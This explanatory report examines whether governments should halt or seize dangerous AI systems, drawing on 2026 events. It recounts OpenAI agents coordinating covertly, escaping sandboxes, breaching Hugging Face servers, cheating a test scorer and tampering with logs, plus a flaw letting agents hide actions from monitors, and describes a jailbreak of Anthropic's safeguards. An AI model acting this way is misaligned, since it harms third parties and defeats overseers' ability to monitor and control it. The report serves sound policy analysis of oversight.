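# Should governments or the military halt or seize a dangerous AI system after a safety failure?

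## What can a government halt or seize, and what counts as a safety failure?

When an AI system fails dangerously, a government can leave the developer to repair it, order the developer to restrict it or switch it off, withdraw a permit, or take over the system or the company behind it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, which amounted to a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic could not check nationality at scale, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Six weeks later Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. In November California Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would let state officials order emergency shutdowns too, according to Jefferson Public Radio's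 *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) says it remains "dangerously unclear" who would shut down an AI system, what they would shut off, and when doing so would be justified. The question of what can be shut off, at least, has a fairly definite answer once one knows how developers make a model and where it runs.

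### How a model is made, stored and run

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model can write software, answer scientific questions and operate a computer. It is a neural network, made of layers of small processing units joined by connections of varying strength. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes training as repeatedly adjusting those strengths, or weights, when the network makes mistakes. Pre-training, the stage that uses the most computing power, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a very large set of numbers, the model weights, and anyone who has them and enough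 computing power can run the model.

With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights on servers it owns or rents. Users send requests through a website or a programming interface and never hold the weights. The developer can switch the model off by no longer answering requests, and can start it again later because the weights are still on its disks. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them, so nobody can recall the model after release.

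Developers also build software around the model. Filters block harmful requests and answers. Scaffolding gives the model memory, a web browser or the ability to run code, so that it can work as an agent, pursuing a goal through many steps with little supervision. A developer can tighten a filter or remove a tool without changing the weights, so a government has options short of a full shutdown.

Companies also use models internally, and may never release some of them to the public. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a company may keep a model to itself permanently and use it to design its successors. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and 20% expected public release. These are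 the opinions of a small sample, but companies have a clear commercial reason to keep such a model to themselves, since it can speed up their own research.

The systems developers use internally can also differ from the ones they release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, which developers build to comply with any request and which their own researchers use. An internal system may have permission to read the company's private code, change experimental code and launch training runs, and employees can rewrite its instructions. Customers, journalists and rivals notice when a public model misbehaves, but they cannot see an internal one. A halt order that covers only public access would therefore not stop the version with the fewest safeguards and the widest permissions.

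Frontier models are also dual-use, because the abilities that make them useful for civilian work can also be used in attacks. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The same findings can be used to repair the flaws or to exploit them. In biology, the same survey reports that o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. That helps a vaccine researcher whose experiment keeps failing, and it could help someone trying to grow a pathogen. How much it would help an attacker is uncertain, because they would still need equipment, materials and laboratory skill. Either way, a government that removes such an ability takes it from legitimate users as well as attackers.

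### Four kinds of failure

Officials use "safety failure" for events that require different remedies. A user may bypass a model's safeguards, its developer may lose control of it, a thief may steal its weights, or it may cause harm while people use it as intended.

A jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that users can still sometimes obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, and that researchers have got past filters by claiming a legitimate scientific purpose. Halting the model prevents further harmful answers but cannot undo those already given. Safeguards remain imperfect across the industry, so if any jailbreak counted as a safety failure, a regulator would have grounds to shut down almost any model. It would be more sensible to judge a jailbreak by what it gives access to, and whether an attacker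 could get the same thing from another model.

Whether loss of control has already happened depends on how it is defined. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and in February 2026 they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for that. Legislators have used a broader definition, which roughly covers a model acting outside its authorised scope in a way its developer did not intend and cannot promptly stop. Anadolu Agency reported that, under the Kill Switch Act as introduced, a model could meet the definition by sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitoring systems or pursuing a goal its developer never intended. OpenAI's models did something similar in July 2026, when they escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The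 bill's emergency powers might not have applied, however, because they generally cover conduct outside structured testing.

A halt can end a loss of control if every running copy is on machines that the developer or its cloud provider controls. It is much less effective if the model has copied itself elsewhere. The California plan would have independent bodies check that a model cannot resist shutdown or copy its components to other servers, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*.

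A halt does very little once a model's weights have been stolen. The thief has what is in effect an open-weight model, whose safeguards are easier to remove and which runs where the developer cannot monitor it. Ordering the developer to switch off its own copy would leave the thief's copy running and deprive defenders of the model. Officials could do more before a theft, by making a developer with poor security take the weights offline. A halt does block distillation, a slower way to get a similar result, because a suspended service gives out no more answers to copy. In distillation, an outsider trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers, and researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples.

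AI systems can cause harm in ordinary use, without an attacker or a rogue model. Models invent facts, write flawed code and give misleading advice, and agents add to the danger because they may act before a person can intervene. Shutting down a model would stop these errors but also all its useful work, so it will usually be better to restrict the model in the setting where it does harm. Very large-scale harm is the exception, and lawmakers differ on what counts as large. The proposed federal Kill Switch Act would allow an emergency order after unintended AI conduct causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. SB 53, California's existing law on frontier models, sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at 50 deaths or losses above $1 billion, and also counts incidents that involve chemical or biological weapons, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies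 to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). California's thresholds govern what companies must assess and report, and do not trigger a shutdown.

### The range of responses

The table runs from the mildest response to the strongest. Some of these powers exist and others are only proposals.

| Response | Who acts | What stops | Who holds the weights afterwards | How it is undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
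| Report and repair | The developer, which informs a regulator | Nothing, unless the developer decides otherwise | The developer | The developer completes the repair |
| Restrict a capability or a class of users | The developer, under a government order | One function, or access for some users | The developer | Officials lift the order and the developer restores access |
| Suspend the model | The developer, under a government order, perhaps with its cloud provider | All outside use | The developer | Officials lift the order or a court blocks it |
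| Stop training and internal use | The developer, under a government order, perhaps with its cloud provider | Training runs, employees' use and internal agents | The developer | The developer restarts from saved weights once officials agree |
| Suspend a licence | A licensing body | Whatever the licence permits, which may be training, release or both | The developer | The body reinstates the licence, or the developer wins an appeal |
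| Seize the model | The executive, through an agency or the military | The developer's control, though the model may keep running | The state, possibly alongside the developer | The state returns the weights and machines, but may have kept a copy |
| Nationalise the developer | The legislature, or the executive under a statute | Private ownership, though the model may keep running | A company the state owns | The state sells the company |

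In every row down to the licence, the developer keeps the weights and the government aims to reduce use of the model. Seizure and nationalisation transfer the weights to the state and don't necessarily reduce use. Evidence that a model is too dangerous to run therefore supports a halt, but anyone who wants the state to take the model must also argue that the state would hold it more safely than the developer does.

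Of the measures in this range, reporting is the one on which American law is furthest along. Under California's SB 53, large developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and submit assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Newsom's recommendations would cut the deadline for incident reports to 48 hours.

Under the federal bill, Homeland Security would order a company to restrict or suspend an AI system, and the company would carry out the order and preserve the weights. Most people call this a kill switch, which is misleading because no official would have a button to press or direct access to the developer's servers. The order could begin by limiting access, reducing computing power or removing a single capability. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a similar state plan,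 in which the developer would act first, any order would use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and the order would end once the danger passes. California has no such power today. Restriction and suspension are also harder to separate in practice than in a table. In June, an order against one class of users resulted in everyone losing access to Anthropic's models.

Stopping training and internal use goes further, because it interrupts work that no customer sees. California's containment protocols would cover restricting access, halting training runs and disabling agents. Newsom's recommendations also include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

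Licensing puts the burden on the developer, who needs permission before anything has gone wrong. A proposed California ballot measure comes close to licensing. It would create a commission to issue, modify or revoke annual certifications and, in limited circumstances, to delay an expansion of a company's AI capabilities, according to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office.

The US government has already threatened something like seizure, but over contract terms, not a safety failure. In early 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that officials could use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry for national defence, to make the company share its technology. Anthropic had objected to the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to the Washington Post report reproduced in The UnPopulist's *The Department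 of Defense Threatens to Appropriate an AI Company*.

Nationalisation, meaning lasting state ownership, has fewer advocates in government. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) argues that it has already begun through equity stakes, procurement, export controls and national-security vetoes, but this is too broad a use of the term. A government that buys a small non-voting stake has not halted the system or moved its weights, so it has not responded to a safety failure. Asked in September whether the government should take stakes in AI companies, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, replied "I hope not" (BOL News, *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*).

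### Regulator, security agency or military

A government consists of bodies with different knowledge and interests, so an argument for giving one of them power over a model may not apply to the others.

A civilian regulator normally works from published rules, gives reasons, faces appeals and has no use of its own for the model. This process suits cases of jailbreaks and harm in ordinary use, where most of the evidence is public and the developer may have a fair reply. But a regulator has little information about developers' internal systems. Kwon and Casper argue that regulators cannot independently determine which of these systems exist or what they can do. Federal review before release does not close this gap. In *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*, Buntz (2026) reported that a June 2026 executive order asks developers to submit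 their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, but that submission is voluntary.

An intelligence or security agency has a better claim to issue the order when a foreign state is trying to steal the weights or use the model for an attack, since much of the evidence will be secret. Secrecy also makes an order harder to contest, because the developer may never see the grounds for it. The Kill Switch Act takes a middle course by having the Homeland Security secretary act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a civilian cyber defence agency, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

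The best argument for using the military is that it has guarded sites, secure networks and people trained to fight off a state attacker, which could matter if thieves were after the weights or a model were attacking critical infrastructure. But the military is also a customer. Three days after the June order on voluntary review, President Trump signed a directive to put the most advanced AI systems into the hands of "America's warfighters and intelligence professionals". A defence department that took over a model on safety grounds would be acquiring something it already wanted to use, and in its dispute with Anthropic, the department wanted fewer limits on use than the company did.

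The Pentagon could also ask a civilian agency to issue an order. Michael, who also sits on Trump's "super intelligence" task force, has vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. The Commerce Department, a civilian agency, used export controls in June.

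## Do developers stop their own systems after a failure?

Governments would have little need for powers to halt or seize AI systems if developers reliably stopped their own when something went wrong. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic halted training, tests and releases several times without being ordered to, and both accepted real delays. But in the best-documented case, OpenAI staff saw warning signs weeks early and let the tests continue, and the victim noticed the attack before OpenAI did.

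### The Hugging Face incident

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI runs the test in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep the agents off the internet. It switches off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have, so that the results reflect a model's full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol agents.

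The trouble had started two months earlier, in May, when agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They left the notes because some of their tasks were impossible without files they could not reach. By May 26, some agents had found a way onto the internet, which was forbidden. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw both the notes and the internet access.

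According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package service to exchange messages and get into the wider network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI took it offline on July 5 and blocked the routes it had found. It resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

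Over the next few days they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Between July 11 and 13 they used these and previously unknown software flaws to run commands on 41 of the company's servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

Three investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. One of the investigators, Greenblatt (2026), wrote in a post of the same name that the agents had a cheat for all of ExploitGym within four hours. The agents then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheat, and also tried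 to tamper with logs.

OpenAI attributes much of this to tasks that had no obvious solution. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents were also trying to defeat a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and had reported it to law enforcement, but did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI's own alert came on July 19, six days after the break-in, when agents were taking over one of its research clusters. OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs that day, connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20 and disclosed the incident publicly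 on July 21.

OpenAI stopped its agents without being ordered to once it understood that they were attacking other systems. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had earlier missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that the leaders handling the July 5 alert did not understand the message board's significance, although another team had seen activity on it in May. The company also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting, but did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

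Giving officials the power to order a shutdown probably wouldn't have helped in June, because they would have known even less than the on-call staff did. Requiring the company to report the first escape might have helped, because someone outside the company could then have asked why the tests were still running.

### What OpenAI stopped, and what restarted it

OpenAI first quarantined the research model's weights and stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. It then decided workload by workload what could resume. On July 20, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed an unrelated halt. Staff using a model built for long tasks saw kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had not caught, and the company suspended their access while it worked on the problem. This is some of the better evidence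 that developers halt systems voluntarily, because the failures occurred in internal use, where outsiders could not have seen them.

A larger pause followed, which OpenAI announced on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

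Many tests of Astra, OpenAI's next model, were also still waiting for more secure environments. OpenAI had said on August 7 that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability in its Preparedness Framework, its own safety policy. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without a person guiding each step. A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

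Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause. She argued that the aim should be enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, whether developers take that time by choice or because they have to, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This is a better test than the number of days, because a two-week pause is too short if the repairs take ten weeks.

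OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, saying that its new safety and security requirements were in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Some of those requirements are substantial. The company now monitors all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and estimates that this takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule had applied to the June 27 alert, staff should have paused the run, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real.

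Despite the new requirements, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The company resumed training on October 1, "11 days" after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause therefore began about September 20, little more than three weeks after the August restart.

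During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed what they found, and that agents could not trivially exploit any of the routes while hiding from its monitors. The company deserves credit for looking this hard and publishing the result. But the agents found these flaws after OpenAI had already judged its environments safe enough to restart a large training run, so the August decision looks premature.

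OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. This decision was costlier because it held back a product that was close to sale.

### Anthropic's delays and its dropped pledge

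On July 30, Anthropic announced that a staff review of 141,000 evaluation runs had found that Claude, its family of models, had hacked three organisations, which the company declined to name. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

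In its best-known delay, announced by chief executive Dario Amodei on November 30, Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. The extra time, at least six weeks, would go mainly towards protecting the weights from theft and improving the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of another, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. As an experiment, after training a model that advances its capabilities, the company will wait 14 days before using that model to help develop a more powerful one.

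However, Amodei says that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the training delay, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The delay is therefore evidence that a company will sometimes slow down before anything has gone wrong. That is arguably more reassuring than stopping after a failure, but it is weaker evidence of what the same company would do under pressure in a crisis. Amodei doesn't consider voluntary restraint sufficient, and wants regulators to be able to block training or deployment when the risks are unacceptable. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

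Anthropic once promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules, to pause training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A real argument for the change is that a careful developer that stops alone may lose the lead to a careless one. But that argument is strongest when the race is closest, which is also when a developer is most tempted to cut corners, so a pledge with this exception gives the public little to rely on.

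Anthropic has reserved the right not to slow down, but it continued to delay models after February when it thought it should. It held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post.

### What a delay costs

The direct costs of a halt are small for companies as large as OpenAI and Anthropic. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the July hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). By comparison, Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on November 19.

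The larger drawback is losing ground to competitors. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic warned investors in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. Tech Trenches reports that the shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway, so the rise is weak evidence that the delay didn't worry investors.

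None of these halts involved withdrawing a model that customers were already paying for. OpenAI kept working on its customer-facing products during the August pause, and Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9, the month it had originally planned to start the delayed training run. Postponing a future product is much easier than switching off one that earns revenue now and that other businesses have built into their own work. The voluntary halts of 2026 are therefore weak evidence of what a developer would do if the dangerous model were its best-selling product.

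### What outsiders could verify

Outsiders know most about the Hugging Face attack, because the victim had its own records and METR and Redwood could examine the agents' behaviour. Even so, OpenAI limited their investigation to July 7 to 13, which left out the missed warnings of May and June, and it could redact their report. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* still objected to the "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence that America's transport accident investigators have, and suggested that the law might have to require this after severe incidents. That seems right to me for incidents with outside victims, who cannot otherwise find out why they were harmed.

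The pauses themselves are harder to check. OpenAI announced on October 23 that training had resumed on October 1, so the public could not have known for three weeks that the halt was over. On October 22, METR and Redwood reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

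On Anthropic's six-week delay, Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The 14-day wait has a similar problem, because it exempts safety and security research and the company decides what counts as such. The blog accepts that Anthropic delayed something. The S-1, filed on October 26, already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's. A White House accord in September encouraged the whole industry to do this. The evaluators could confirm the dates and the reasons for a restart if they were free to publish what they found.

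### Failures that surfaced late

Other failures took months to become public. Google's Gemini hacked into three companies in May during a test of its cyber abilities. Google disclosed this on September 18, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. The Australian government learned in September of a June breach of a Medicare portal. Since July, OpenAI has reviewed its models' past activity and notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity tied to its agents.

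Victims can't always tell whose model attacked them. Hugging Face, for example, didn't know for five days. When AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, the research lab Transluce found tactics consistent with those of OpenAI's agents but could not confidently attribute the attempts to the company.

It is impossible to calculate how often developers stop after a failure, because the public record contains only failures that a company, a victim or a journalist brought to light. It omits cases where a developer noticed a failure, carried on and told nobody, as well as failures that no one noticed. It also omits the small halts that engineers make routinely and never announce, which would make companies look less careful than they are. The first omission probably distorts the record more, since a company has good reason to publicise a pause and to keep quiet about a warning it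 ignored.

The evidence does not show that compulsion is unnecessary. OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that they will stop work for weeks at a time, but OpenAI recognised its most serious failure late and probably restarted too early, and no outsider had the right to question either judgment. Mandatory incident reports and an independent check before a restart would address those mistakes more directly than a power to switch models off. The main argument for that power is that a developer might know a profitable model is dangerous and still want to sell it, a situation these voluntary halts did not test.

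## What happened when the US government took two models offline in June 2026?

The Trump administration says Anthropic learned of a serious flaw in a new model and kept selling it. Anthropic says the flaw was minor and that rival models could do the same things. In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls, which lasted 18 days. Rozenshtein, a law professor, notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that this was the first time the US government had used them to control access to an AI model.

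### From release to restart

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of hacking. When a classifier blocks a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. These safeguards mattered because the company says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts.

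Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House. The administration then asked Anthropic to pull Fable voluntarily and Amodei resisted, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

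At 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring it from giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model without a licence. The ban included foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were needed, according to a Bloomberg report republished by News Times (2026). HSF Kramer, a law firm, says the Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so by midnight it had switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed online.

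Two weeks of talks followed. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). On June 26 Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time".

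The version with fewer safeguards came back first, while Fable 5 remained under the original controls. This makes sense if officials were worried mainly about who could use the model, because a power company that already has permission to look for software flaws doesn't need to jailbreak it.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable's users regained access the next day. According to a letter seen by Reuters, he lifted them after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. He could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

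### How serious was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the administration's side. In Rozenshtein's summary of his account, a credible partner of both Anthropic and the government demonstrated the jailbreak, officials asked the company to fix the flaw or pull the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In his account, the government reluctantly used export controls as a last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

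On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. It said the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. It argued that if a finding like this justified a recall, no frontier developer could release anything.

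On June 30, Anthropic disclosed that Fable had written code to exploit a vulnerability, which its June 12 statement had not mentioned. Writing an exploit goes further than finding a flaw, and Sacks may have had this in mind when he spoke of a weapon. But Anthropic also reported that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5 (one of its weaker models), OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7. Several of them also found the same vulnerabilities.

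Even if those results are right, they don't fully answer the administration's concerns. Fable's safeguards protected a much more capable model than Haiku, so a flaw in them could matter more than a similar flaw in a rival's. Anthropic says it sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and that the Amazon technique only got through requests within that margin. The company would be much more worried by a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, and it said on June 30 that nobody had found one for Fable.

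Both sides were more confident than the independent testing justified. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that summary is fair, testers in Lutnick's own department thought well of the safeguards he had judged inadequate. But Anthropic wrote it while trying to repair its relationship with the government and reassure customers.

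Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau that administers export controls, also pointed to CAISI when members of Congress asked him in July who had assessed the risk. He said the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He did not say in that account what the evaluation had found.

At least one outside expert who saw the Amazon research was unimpressed by it. The chief executive of a cybersecurity company told Fortune that the work was not geared towards offence (Ma, 2026). The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the order, quotes a researcher who said the Amazon team had asked "questions normal defenders would ask AI". The chief executive and the researcher may be the same person.

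One secondhand report suggests a more serious problem. News Anyway's *Legion Lawsuit Over Anthropic Models Tests US Export Control Power* (2026) repeats another outlet's claim that, four days before the order, the red-team lead at the UK's AI Security Institute said its testers had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak of Fable. That falls short of a completed jailbreak. Still, if American officials had heard about it, their alarm would be easier to understand than it is from the Amazon report alone.

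On balance, the evidence favours Anthropic's account of what the Amazon technique produced. It doesn't settle whether the technique was a sign of wider weakness, which would take test results that neither Anthropic nor the government has published.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

Congress gave the Commerce Department its present authority over civilian exports in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises this authority through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover intangible "technology" as well as physical goods. Writing a new rule usually takes time because the public gets a chance to comment. BIS can avoid this delay by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The requirement takes effect immediately. BIS had already used such letters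 to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

Lutnick cited two provisions in his letter, according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. One is a regulation about military-intelligence uses by specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. It is a strange basis for an order that also applied to Canadians, and Lutnick did not say which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

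That second provision may have required Commerce to follow certain procedures. In a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members from both parties asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that they say the Act requires before Commerce identifies an emerging technology. Kessler later told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter didn't need one. This may be true of these letters in general, but it doesn't explain why the Act's process for emerging technology would not apply.

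A harder question is whether anyone exported anything. An export usually means sending an item out of the country, but under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country. Citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons. So if a company in San Francisco gives controlled technology to an employee on a temporary visa, the law treats it as an export to the employee's home country.

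The rule fits model weights fairly well, because the weights are the technology and an employee who handles them directly has received it. But Fable was a hosted model, so ordinary users never received its weights. Rozenshtein points out that a control on the weights alone would therefore have restricted not those users but Anthropic's own foreign staff, including some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

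To reach the users, Commerce had to treat access as an export. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this "a considerable stretch". Users see only the model's answers, not its architecture or source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS said that theoretical or potential access to technology does not count as a release unless it reveals the technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

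Commerce could reply that access to a model does reveal something, because a rival can train a copy on the model's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The essay responds with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write human-readable source code and convert it into object code, which a computer runs. A skilled engineer can, with difficulty, reconstruct something like the source code from the object code, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's answers one. The analogy is good but not perfect, since distillation can be cheap and reproduces a model's abilities without recovering its original weights.

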